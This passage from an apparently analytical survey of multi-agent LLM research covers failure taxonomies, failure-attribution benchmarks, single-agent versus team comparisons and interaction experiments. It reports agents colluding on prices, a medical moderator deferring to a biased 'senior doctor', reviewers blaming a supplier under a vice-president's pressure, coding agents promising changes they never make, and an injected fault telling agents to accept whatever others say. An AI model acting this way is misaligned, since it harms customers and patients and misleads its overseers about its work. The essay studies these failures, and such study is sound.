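One response to a catalogue's heavy dependence on its sample is to build a separate catalogue for each system. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include some of MAST's creators, presents a procedure for this called AdaMAST. Language models read a system's traces, propose failure modes and merge duplicates. Four language models then independently apply the draft to traces not used to write it, and the procedure revises the draft if they disagree too much. Every catalogue has the same three parts, for faults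 in the system as a whole, in particular roles and in knowledge of the subject, but the failure modes within them come from the traces. One such mode is a programming agent choosing a quick step-by-step strategy for a problem that needs a more thorough method.

Cemri and colleagues compared the catalogues for six domains using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of modes two catalogues share by the number of distinct modes in the two combined. The average was only 0.14, but it rose to 0.50 when they mapped the modes onto a common set of broad families. Some of the difference at the detailed level could come from the procedure itself, which might produce somewhat different catalogues if run twice on the same system.

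A catalogue can also go out of date. In one experiment, an automated search repeatedly rewrote a system that solved olympiad problems, using the catalogue to diagnose the system's failures. By the 92nd round, 12 of 28 earlier failure modes had stopped appearing.

Li and colleagues report a result that seems to point the other way. After fixing their 65 types, they collected 69 failures from papers published later, and 68 fitted an existing type. However, the 65 types include general labels for failures that fit nothing more specific, so a new failure is more likely to fit one of them. The two results are compatible if only the broad categories carry over between systems.

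Practical comparisons support this reading. Cemri and colleagues made agents stop at set points and check their own work against a list of failure modes. On 50 software bugs, an agent using GPT-5 fixed 50% without these checks, 60% when it reflected in its own words, 68% with MAST's list and 70% with a list made for that system, a difference of one bug between the two lists. In the search on olympiad problems, the final systems solved 87.9% of 655 new problems with free-form feedback, 89.5% with feedback based on MAST and 91.9% with the tailored catalogue, though each figure comes from one run of the search. MAST was evidently still useful, even though Cemri, Pan and colleagues derived it from quite different systems.

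None of these catalogues can therefore establish what share of failures comes from interaction. A sample of GitHub reports would give a lower share than MAST's because it includes many broken services, and a sample of debates would give a higher one. To learn how far someone could have predicted a particular system's failures from its agents, we have to examine those failures one at a time.

### Naming the agent and the step

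*Failure attribution* is the task of finding where a particular run went wrong. The best-known benchmark for it is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 records of failed runs, and human experts marked one agent and one step in each as the cause. A language model must identify both from the record. The best method in the original study named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Accuracy on steps fell as records got longer, from around 15% for records of ten steps to almost zero for records of nearly a hundred.

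Later methods have tried to imitate causal reasoning. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would reverse the failure. If several errors contributed and no single correction would be enough, the decisive error is the one whose correction would help most. A language model lists everything that looks slightly wrong in the record, then draws a graph of which steps depended on which. It links two steps only if it judges that the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The model proposes a decisive error from this graph, then moves to neighbouring steps and estimates, for each, how the run would have ended if everything up to that point had been correct.

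Wang and colleagues tested six models on Who&When and report improvements in step accuracy of up to 8.27% over the best earlier methods. Their method uses the correct answer to the task, which someone investigating a new failure may not have. It also never reruns the agents. To judge a correction, it combines the corrected early steps with the original later steps and asks a model to estimate the outcome. In a real run, the correction would enter the histories of later agents, which might then write quite different messages. This is a serious weakness for interaction failures, which depend on how agents respond to one another.

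### When experts disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) disputes the assumption that each failure has one correct attribution. In one example, an agent began a run by writing code. An analyst who thinks the agent should have searched the web first will blame that step, while one who accepts starting with code will blame a later step. Both judgments are reasonable, because the point at which a run went wrong depends on what the agent should have done instead.

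To measure the problem, In and colleagues built MP-Bench, a benchmark of 289 records. Three experts independently read every record, marked each step they considered a cause of the failure, and wrote down what the agent should have done instead. This took about 346 hours in total. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

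This much disagreement makes a single official answer hard to defend, but it does not show that all the answers are valid. One expert may have missed an error, or marked minor errors that another left out. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so two might have agreed on the most important error and still produced different lists. The question in Who&When is narrower, and experts might agree on it more often.

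In and colleagues also argue that language models do this task better than earlier benchmarks suggested. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it blamed them, and compared this with the ranking from the three experts using a score called nDCG, which is 1 when the most widely blamed steps are at the top in the right order. On records averaging 33 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random guessing scored 0.13. On records averaging 8 steps, Claude scored 0.79 and random guessing 0.31. The models do much better than chance, but nDCG gives credit here for any step that at least one expert marked, so it can't be compared with the 14.2% on Who&When. It also doesn't show that the models are good at finding the step that mattered most.

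Expert labels are judgments about a transcript. Repairing a step and rerunning the system from that point would be better evidence that the step mattered. Researchers who did this many times for each candidate step might well find several whose repair makes success much more likely.

### A failure with two possible repairs

In a hypothetical case, a choir uses two agents to hire a hall. The scheduling agent collects the singers' replies, finds that 4 May suits them best, and sends the booking agent the date "04/05", with the day first. The booking agent reads dates with the month first and books the hall for 5 April.

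Changing the scheduling agent so that it writes the month first would have prevented the failure. So would changing the booking agent so that it reads the day first. Doing both brings the failure back:

| Scheduling agent writes | Booking agent reads | Hall booked for |
|---|---|---|
| 04/05 (day first) | month first | 5 April (wrong) |
| 05/04 (month first) | month first | 4 May (right) |
| 04/05 (day first) | day first | 4 May (right) |
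| 05/04 (month first) | day first | 5 April (wrong) |

If the decisive error is the earliest action whose correction would reverse the failure, the scheduling agent is to blame, but only because it acted first. It wrote its message correctly under one convention, and the booking agent read it correctly under another. A panel of experts might well disagree about which agent made the mistake, and studying the transcript further would not settle the question.

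This matters for anyone who hopes to find the fault inside one network. A researcher who studied the booking agent's activations might discover how it turns "04/05" into 5 April. That would explain the booking, but the same process gives the right date whenever another agent writes the month first. Whether the process is a fault depends on the other agent's date format, so the researcher could not tell from the booking agent's network alone. If two teams each repaired one network without consulting the other, they would end up in the last row of the table.

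As with the two drivers, someone who knew that the two agents were connected could still have *predicted* this failure from separate tests of each. The painter problem in MAST's traces was different, because that agent's answer would have been wrong whichever agent read it, so it makes sense to look for the fault in its network. Attributing a failure to an agent and a step does not distinguish between these cases. Before examining a network for the cause, researchers would need to check whether the same behaviour would still be a mistake with a different partner.

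## Comparing one agent with a team, and how errors pass between agents

The simplest way to predict a team's success rate is to multiply the success rates of its members. Suppose several agents work in sequence, each does its step correctly 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and nobody repairs mistakes. A three-step chain then succeeds 73% of the time (0.9³), and a five-step chain 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If a checker repairs half the errors after each step, each step is right 95% of the time and the five-step chain succeeds 77% of the time.

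This prediction needs only solo tests and a count of the steps. It does not imply that a team will do worse than one agent, because a single agent that performs the same five steps with the same 90% success rate on each also succeeds 59% of the time. The team does worse only if passing work between agents adds errors. If each of the four handoffs loses something essential 5% of the time, the team's success rate drops to 48%. Comparing a team with one agent on the same work is therefore a way to measure how much the interaction between agents helps or hurts.

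The model leaves out correlations between errors, which can arise when agents share a language model, for example, and can help or hurt. If all five agents fail on the same tenth of the tasks, the chain succeeds on 90% of them instead of 59%. But a majority vote among three agents, each right 90% of the time, is right at least 97% of the time if their errors are independent, and only 90% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. The model also ignores that an error can grow as it passes between agents, as the surplus in the lunch order did, and that a later agent can correct it.

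### A controlled comparison of five arrangements

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent: three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Decentralised: three agents debate over three rounds and settle on an answer.
- Centralised: a coordinator divides the work among three agents and checks what they return, for up to five rounds.
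- Hybrid: a coordinator directs the agents, who can also message one another to a limited extent.

The 2026 revision of the paper covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement and a set of tasks. The nine main models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. The table's first column of figures gives the average success rate of a single agent, and the other columns give the change relative to that rate.

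| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
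| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Across all the tasks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, so the average conceals nearly everything of interest.

The crafting tasks show why a team can do worse than a single agent. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the work of a third agent was necessary. Financial analysis was easier to divide, since one agent could read the news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations.

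Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when a task divides into parallel parts and hurt when each step depends on the one before. This is plausible, and someone could tell which kind of task they have without running any agents. But the evidence for losses of 39% to 70% on sequential tasks comes from one game. The paper also gives each set of tasks a complexity score, which it bases partly on how much teams struggled with those tasks, so the score isn't an independent prediction. The scores for financial analysis and crafting are also almost the same, at 0.407 and 0.419.

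The researchers kept the tools and task prompts the same and aimed to give every arrangement the same amount of computation, but the amounts seem to have differed. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three debating agents could take 27 in total. Single agents also achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as centralised teams, with nearly equal success rates, so the teams must have used more tokens. This makes the teams' losses more striking, but some of their gains may come from extra computation rather than teamwork.

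### How far errors grew

Kim and colleagues also report how much each arrangement amplified errors. Taking a single agent as 1, the figures are 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid, 7.8 for decentralised and 17.2 for independent ones. These are estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, so they do not mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes. The researchers also divided the team's failure rate by the single agent's, which gave a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3. The overall success rates in the paper imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent teams and almost exactly 1 for the other three.

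Even as a measure of extra work, 17.2 is hard to interpret, because independent agents exchange no messages and Kim and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper a 0% rate of coordination failures for such teams. These teams have no agent to catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. When Kim and colleagues included the measure in a statistical model of success, it had no detectable effect of its own.

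The paper's counts of particular errors are more useful. Single agents failed to use facts they had already established at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. Numerical errors fell from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3% in centralised and decentralised teams, but rose to 26.4% in hybrid teams as rounding errors passed between agents.

Teams with some form of checking reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average. This is a cruder measure than the repair rate used above, but it suggests that assuming half the errors are repaired is optimistic. With a repair rate of 22.7%, the five-step chain would succeed 67% of the time rather than 77%.

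### Predicting the best arrangement

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate. Some of its inputs are available without running a team: a general ability score for the model, the number of tools, the number of agents and a single agent's success rate on the task. The others come from traces of team runs: the number of extra turns, the number of messages per turn, the overlap between agents' work, success relative to turns taken, and the error amplification described above. The researchers used the same trace measurements for an arrangement on every task, so these inputs add little information beyond which arrangement is in use.

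The equation explained about 37% of the variation in success rates on configurations left out of the fitting. A version with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so measuring the team runs added very little. This gives some hope of predicting how well teams will do without running them, though both versions left most of the variation unexplained.

The equation seemed much better at choosing between arrangements. It identified the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for guessing. These configurations came from the same six sets of tasks as the rest of the data, although the paper sometimes calls them unseen tasks. The equation had therefore already used results from other models and arrangements on those sets. It had difficulty predicting success rates when the researchers held out a whole set of tasks. The 87%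 figure doesn't show that it could pick the right arrangement for a new kind of work.

It also failed on newer models. Kim and colleagues used it to predict web research results for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. For all three, it predicted that a hybrid team would do best, with a success rate of 56%. Hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and another kind of team did better with each model.

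From the same analysis, the researchers derive a practical rule that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They regard this as their most robust finding, but its statistical support is weaker than they suggest. The rule is expressed by a term in their equation that combines single-agent success with team size. That term is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) once the researchers account for the tendency of configurations on the same tasks to resemble one another. The term for single-agent success alone remains significant, but it mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

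### Equal tools and equal budgets

A team may outperform a single agent only because it does more thinking. To control for this, Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and a team the same total number of reasoning tokens, which the team's agents divided among themselves. The questions required combining several facts. The teams used one of five designs, including a sequence of workers, a debate, and a panel with a sceptic.

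At every token budget except the smallest, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. With 500 tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average, a debate 38.0% and a sequence of workers 37.6%. With only 100 tokens, debates led 37.0% to 29.0%, but the models produced almost no useful reasoning at that budget. Tran and Kiela also found that the limit did not work properly with Google's Gemini models. Teams make several calls to the model, and with Gemini they produced more visible reasoning than a single agent under the same nominal limit, a difference that could be mistaken for a benefit of teamwork.

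Their explanation uses a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team's agents write on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Anyone who has C could write the same messages and then do whatever their recipient would have done, so the best possible use of C is at least as good as the best possible use of M. In the lunch example, an agent with all the parents' replies could have worked out the figure of 145, but no agent could recover the replies from that figure.

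The theorem concerns the best possible use of the information, but real models often use long inputs badly. A short message that leaves out irrelevant material may therefore help, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams will catch up with single agents as this problem gets worse. The theorem also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C. Agents that search different documents can gather information that a single agent would not have time to find, which may have happened in the financial tasks.

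The pattern is similar when agents act on real software. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares a single agent with a pair, a planner and an executor, on 729 tasks in business systems such as ServiceNow and GitLab. The pair used the same model and tools as the single agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the single agent succeeded on 72.7% of tasks and the pair on 74.8%. With Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 78.7% and 78.8%. The pair made about 50% more tool calls than the single agent, and it cost 43% more with Sonnet and 16% more with Opus. On the GitLab tasks, the pair was about four points ahead with Sonnet and about four behind with Opus, so differences of this size on one system probably mean little.

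Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote down their predictions before running the agents, which is unusual in this literature. They used Claude Opus 4.6 in five arrangements to forecast 100 questions from a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events. They kept the model, tools and prompt template fixed but let the total computation vary.

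For each arrangement, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted a pattern in two components of forecasting skill, calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Three of the five predictions were right about the direction, but no difference between any two arrangements remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The results are therefore weak support for predicting a team's forecasting skill from how its agents are connected.

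### Losses when agents share code

Software is useful for studying losses between agents because tests can show whether the finished parts work together. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues' *CooperBench* (2026) had two agents each add a different feature to the same program. The agents worked in separate copies of it and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, they also had a single agent build both features.

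The features were always compatible, and the researchers had written a joint solution for each group to prove it. But in 77.3% of the 652 tasks, the separate reference solutions conflicted in the code. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent. Multiplying the success rates for each feature would predict no difference, because the single agent and the pair had to build the same two features. Messages between the agents reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate.

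Anyone who read both feature descriptions could have foreseen many of the overlaps. It is much harder to predict, from the descriptions or from tests of each agent on its own feature, how often two agents would fail to resolve an overlap they were free to discuss.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compares one agent with two in a setting that largely rules out lack of individual ability as an explanation for failure. The agents had access to the tests used to judge their work. On examples labelled contradictory, one agent given both requirements passed 98% of the time, while two agents working in parallel, each given only one of the requirements, passed 38% of the time. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the figures were 96% and 32%.

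When the second agent instead started from the first agent's finished code, the pair recovered much of the loss with about the same number of tokens. The loss fits the definition of an interaction failure well, since the agents and requirements stayed the same and only the order of work changed. Giving each agent a second turn raised the cost to 1.7–2 times that of a single agent and did not improve the results. Taking turns is also impractical in a large organisation, where hundreds of people may have agents working on the same code at once.

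Better instructions help only up to a point. *The Specification Gap* (2026) examines agents that write separate parts of a program from descriptions of varying detail. A single agent beat the team at every level of detail, by 25 to 39 percentage points across two models. The team's disadvantage was larger than in the business tasks, probably because the planner and executor in those tasks worked on one job together, while these agents had to write parts that fit together without seeing each other's work.

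Agents can also lose work when they take turns. *Handoff Debt* (2026) is named for the extra work a coding agent does when it takes over another's unfinished task and has to rediscover what the first agent already knew. A finished program contains the result of the first agent's work but may not show the reasons for it or the approaches that agent tried and abandoned. The meaning of a message can also change as agents relay it.

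### Good scores with broken coordination

Comparisons of success rates can miss failures of coordination. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) studied systems in which an algorithm chooses the agents' roles and connections to suit a set of training questions, then tested each system on questions from other subjects. A system trained on legal questions answered 41.8% of science questions correctly, slightly more than the 38.9% achieved by a system trained on science.

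Its agents did not appear to be working as a team. In one trace, an agent assigned to extract legal text tried to do a physics calculation. So and colleagues call this *illusory coordination*, meaning high accuracy despite a breakdown in collaboration. They measured it with two scores. The first is high when an agent's output resembles its role description and differs from the other agents' outputs. The legal system's score on science questions was 22% of its score on legal ones. The second estimates whether the messages an agent receives are useful and influence its output. It was strongly negative for the legal system on science questions.

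These scores are only indirect evidence. If three agents all solve a problem correctly, their outputs will resemble one another, and the first score will register this as a loss of distinct roles. Neither score correlated more than weakly with accuracy (−0.10 to 0.12 across six sets of questions). A system's success rate therefore gives little indication of whether its agents are using one another's work.

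In a further experiment, So and colleagues replaced the connections between agents with ones chosen for another subject, and accuracy changed by between −5.4 and +2.8 percentage points. Replacing the roles reduced it by 8.6 to 18.6 points. This suggests that the instructions given to each agent mattered more in these systems than who could message whom, and that researchers could study much of the effect of an agent's instructions without the rest of the team.

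An illusory team may do well until it gets a question that no single agent can answer. In Tran and Kiela's terms, it uses a team's token budget for what amounts to one agent's work.

### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

An agent may know what its partner will do and still not adapt to it. In a hypothetical game, two agents each choose a red or a blue table in every round and score only if they choose the same one. The first agent alternates between the tables. The second can predict the first one's choice correctly every time, but always chooses red because it earns slightly more there. They match in half of the rounds, although the second agent could have used its predictions to match in all of them. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), discusses this kind of gap between predicting and adapting as the "literal–functional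 gap".

Asking a model to predict its partner's action and asking it to choose its own are different inputs, and the definition of a policy does not require the two answers to be consistent. A test of prediction can therefore mislead us about how an agent will coordinate. A peer-response test would be safer because it records what the agent does.

The coding experiments provide the clearest evidence. *AECP* (2026), which proposes a way for coding agents to keep track of shared commitments, summarises three causes of failure that Khatua and colleagues identified. Sometimes the agents never establish the information they need for a joint decision. Sometimes an agent receives its partner's plans but does not account for them in its own code. Sometimes an agent promises a change and doesn't make it, while its partner proceeds as if it had. In the last two cases, the agents communicate but don't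 act on what they communicated.

An agent that has read its partner's plan doesn't need to predict it, so these failures look like a problem with acting on information. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody seems to have stopped these agents and asked what they expected their partners to do. Some would probably have answered wrongly, since Khatua and colleagues also found agents with mistaken expectations about their partners' plans, and agents that overwrote code believing the changes would merge cleanly.

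Evidence from coordination games points in a similar direction but does not separate the two abilities. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a benchmark by Agashe and colleagues that uses Overcooked, a game about preparing meals together, and Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The models did well when the players clearly shared the same knowledge, and did worse as the games required more reasoning about what a partner knew or intended. A poor score in Hanabi could come from misjudging the partner, or from judging the partner correctly and then playing the wrong card.

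Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, summarises an experiment called Silo-Bench, in which researchers divided the information for 30 kinds of computing problem among several agents and ran 1,620 trials. The agents formed suitable connections and exchanged the information they needed, but often failed to combine it into a correct answer. Meiklejohn concludes that this is a reasoning problem that better message passing won't fix. If so, a peer-response test could detect it.

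### Whether better models will remove these losses

Many of the experiments above used models that are now out of date, and stronger models may coordinate better. Kim and colleagues report results for each model separately on two sets of tasks, which allows a rough check. The table compares older and newer models from the same product line, with team figures averaged over the four arrangements.

| Model | Software bugs: single agent | Software bugs: teams | Command line: single agent | Command line: teams |
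|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 66% | 60% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 39% | 20% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 73% | 60% | 50% |

The objection holds for failures in general, since teams of newer models did better than teams of older ones in every case. But single agents improved too. On the software tasks, the teams' disadvantage shrank from 25 points to 9 with Claude and from 11 to about 8 with Gemini. On the command-line tasks, teams went from slightly ahead of single agents with the older models to 10 to 16 points behind with the newer ones. Each single-agent figure comes from only 20 tasks, so a few lucky runs could account for several of these changes.

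If anything, the results on web research favour teams. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 45%, 36% and 34% as single agents, and their best teams scored between 48% and 50%. Part of this advantage comes from comparing each single agent with the best of four teams.

In CooperBench, the performance gap between one agent and two was larger for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for the weaker Qwen models, partly because the Qwen models did badly even when one agent built both features. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. When a task is nearly impossible for one agent, two agents can't do much worse, and on a very easy task they may have little to coordinate. As models improve, more of the difficult tasks should become moderately difficult for them, so the gap could grow on those tasks while it closes on the easier ones.

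Some abilities may make teams more fragile. Meiklejohn describes another experiment, MAS-FIRE, in which researchers deliberately introduced faults into teams of agents. One fault was an instruction to accept whatever another agent said. GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness against this fault and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes the difference to GPT-5 being better at following instructions, including bad ones. This is only one of the 15 kinds of fault in the experiment, and an agent that obeys an instruction to trust other agents is arguably doing what its designer asked. But obedience would look like a strength in a test of a single agent, which would not reveal that it can be a weakness in a team.

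All four models in the table date from 2025, and their developers have since released considerably stronger ones. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, did as well in a pair as alone on the business tasks. In more recent runs by Shekkizhar and colleagues, which included Claude Opus 5, some lead agents still failed to consult their teammates. Neither study compared generations of models on the same tasks with the agents connected in the same way, so the results do not show how quickly these losses are shrinking.

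## Experiments that change only how the agents interact

Comparing one agent with a team changes many things at once, including how often the system calls the model, how much each agent reads and who checks the result. A narrower experiment keeps the team and changes one feature of how its members interact, such as who sees whose messages, who has authority, how many agents hold each opinion or what the rules reward. If the failure rate then rises or falls sharply, the failure meets the definition of an interaction failure.

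Huang and colleagues designed experiments of this kind for 15 risks in small simulated workflows. They say they varied only features of the interaction, but in several experiments they did so by changing sentences in some agents' prompts. This matters for prediction because a researcher can make the same change when testing an agent alone. Most conditions had three to ten runs. Huang and colleagues do not name the model used in the four main experiments described here. Other experiments in the paper used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025 or earlier.

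One of the 15 risks never appeared. In all ten runs, two agents running GPT-4o-mini failed to pass a secret number through a third agent that blocked anything numerical.

### Sellers who settle on high prices

In the pricing experiment, three agents sell the same product, which costs each of them 10 per unit. In each of ten rounds, every seller posts a price and a short message to the others. The seller with the lowest price makes the sale, and sellers who tie share the profit. If all three charge 15, each earns about 1.67 in that round. A seller who drops to 14 while the others stay at 15 earns 4. Competition should therefore push the price down almost to 10.

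Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices climbed over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more. No version of the prompt mentioned coordination. Collusion occurred in 1 of 5 runs with the basic prompt, in none of 5 when the prompt also advised sellers to value long-term returns, and in 3 of 5 when it added a patient, reward-seeking persona to that advice. The researchers suspect that more capable and more human-like agents will collude more often, but five runs per prompt are too few to show it. If the two longer prompts were equally likely to produce collusion, a split as uneven as none and three would occur about one time in six.

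The transcripts show that in one run, all three sellers charged 15 from the first round and wrote messages about working together and avoiding price wars. Huang and colleagues classify the experiment as *tacit collusion*, the economists' term for firms keeping prices high without an agreement, but these sellers agreed openly. In another run, the price climbed from 12 to 15 as the sellers copied one another's increases. One said it was matching the higher price "to stay competitive". A seller could win the whole sale by charging less, so this reason makes little sense, and it suggests that the agents were partly just going along with one another.

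Huang and colleagues ran no single-agent baseline, and it is hard to see what one would be, since a lone seller has no rival to undercut. A researcher could easily run a peer-response test by showing one seller a record in which everyone charged 15 and exchanged friendly messages, then counting how often that seller undercut the others.

But the test would have to be precise. Suppose the sellers agree on 15 in the first round and each then keeps to it with a fixed probability in each of the nine remaining rounds. The agreement lasts to the end only if all 27 decisions keep to it. This happens in 25% of runs if the probability is 95% (0.95²⁷), and in 76% if it is 99%. A test with a few dozen trials could not distinguish these two probabilities.

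In an earlier and better-known experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents running GPT-4 repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The agents could see past prices but could not send each other messages. They soon settled on prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high the prices went.

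Fish and her colleagues also tested whether the model could set a profitable price as the only seller. Passing this solo test shows only that an agent can price well. They then examined how the agents reasoned about departing from the high price, and found that reasoning about the risk of starting a price war helped keep it high. This comes closer to a peer-response test, because it concerns what an agent expects its rival to do and how it would react.

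*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites further market experiments in which agents divided up commodities or competed less without being told to. It concludes that individually well-behaved agents can drift into collusion that is "invisible to single-agent audits". The claim is plausible if an audit never shows the agent a rival, but much less plausible if the audit includes a rival's prices.

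### A majority against an expert

Huang and colleagues tested the influence of a majority in two ways. In the first, seven agents relied on popular news sources and three checked specialist ones. All ten discussed a widely shared story about a revolutionary battery, which was false because the underlying research had been retracted. A summary agent read all their judgments and gave a verdict. After five rounds, it wrongly called the story true in 6 out of 10 runs.

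The other experiment is more useful because it varied the make-up of the group. A new smartphone overheats, and the agents debate the remedy. Analysts, who have read thousands of complaints about heat and battery life, want to slow the processor down. Software engineers have found a bug in the graphics driver and want to fix that instead, which is the correct answer. A moderator, whose prompt gives it an initial preference, hears everyone and chooses. The table shows how much of the moderator's output supported the wrong remedy. (The percentages for groups with an engineer majority come from subtracting the reported support for the right remedy from 100%.)

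| Moderator's initial preference | 7 analysts, 3 engineers | 3 analysts, 7 engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the processor (wrong) | 66.6% | 27.5% |
| Fix the bug (right) | 50% | 2.5% |

Changing the majority moved the moderator by 39 to 48 percentage points, and changing its own initial preference moved it by 17 to 25. These figures are rough because each condition had only four runs. In all four runs where the moderator started with the right answer but most analysts disagreed, it had abandoned that answer by the last round.

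When the engineers were in the majority, the same tendency helped, and three of the four moderators that started with the wrong answer changed to the right one. Following the majority is reasonable for an agent that cannot check the evidence itself, as long as the majority is usually right and its members reached their views separately. Here seven analysts repeated one kind of evidence, so their agreement should have counted for little more than a single analyst's opinion.

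Huang and colleagues did not give the moderator the two sets of evidence without debaters, so we don't know which remedy it would have chosen then. The comparison between the two columns partly makes up for this. A peer-response test would probably have shown the effect, because the moderator's job is almost entirely reading other agents' messages. A researcher could write ten such messages, seven for one side and three for the other, and then reverse the numbers. This test would not show how the debaters change their arguments after hearing each other. In the battery experiment, for example, one of the seven responded to the retraction by calling it a normal setback on the way to a breakthrough.

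### Deference to authority

The paper's starkest result comes from a medical pipeline of five agents that treat a patient with severe pneumonia, each speaking once in a fixed order. The first adds risk scores to the patient's record. The second recommends a combination of drugs, in line with clinical guidelines. The third plays a strongly biased senior doctor who prefers a single antibiotic. The fourth checks for allergies, dosing errors and similar problems, and the fifth writes the final plan.

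Huang and colleagues ran the pipeline ten times without telling the last two agents that the third was an authority, and the final plan followed the guidelines every time. They then added text to the last two agents' prompts that described the third as highly experienced and noted that authorities can be wrong. The final plan followed the biased doctor in all ten runs. In one run, the fifth agent justified the choice by its own "clinical gestalt" and experience, and rated its confidence as very high.

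The order of the agents and the senior doctor's instructions were the same in both conditions. The difference between 0 out of 10 and 10 out of 10 is far too large to be chance, but it comes from one kind of case and one wording, so it does not show how often such a label would mislead agents in general.

The fifth agent speaks last and only once, so a researcher could save the other agents' messages, give them to the fifth agent with and without the added text, and observe much of the effect without running the system. However, the fourth agent also changed its recommendation when it read the text, so messages saved from the first condition would understate the pressure on the fifth. Testing the fourth agent first and passing its new answer to the fifth would solve this.

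Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, studied deference with newer models. They built five simulated company workflows and ran them 1,158 times in total, using ten models for each, including GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. In one workflow, reviewers write the official account of what caused an incident. Someone in the company tells them that an outside supplier was to blame, although the records point to an internal cause.

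The reviewers wrongly blamed the supplier in 1.7% of runs when the claim came from an intern and in 20.0% when it came from a vice-president with power over them. They also opened fewer of the records when the claim came from the vice-president, so deference seems to have led to errors partly by discouraging them from looking.

The vice-president had both a title and power, so Ma and colleagues ran 48 more episodes to separate the effects of the two. The table shows how often the official account gave any wrong cause, with 12 episodes in each cell.

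| Who made the claim | Has power over the reviewer | Has no such power |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Engineer | 58.3% | 33.3% |

Power raised the error rate by 25 points, but the senior title alone did not raise it. The result for power falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The result for the title seems to conflict with the medical experiment, where a description of someone's experience was enough to have an effect. A claim to expertise may persuade models in a way that a job title does not, or such labels may have less influence on newer models. Nobody has tested both kinds of cue on the same models.

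In this workflow, GPT-5.6 Sol played the person making the claim, regardless of which model was being tested. The experiment is therefore already close to a peer-response test, and the tendency appeared in it.

### Duplicated work under half-clear instructions

In the experiment on dividing up work, one agent received a request for a market report on a new coffee shop and assigned parts of the report to three workers. Each agent spoke once. The request came in three versions. The clearest named three separate sections, on customers, competitors, and marketing and pricing. The middle one asked for a detailed analysis of competitors and for pricing ideas based on it. The vaguest asked for a market overview and business strategy. GPT-5 scored each run from 1 to 10 for duplicated work. There were three runs per condition, 18 in total.

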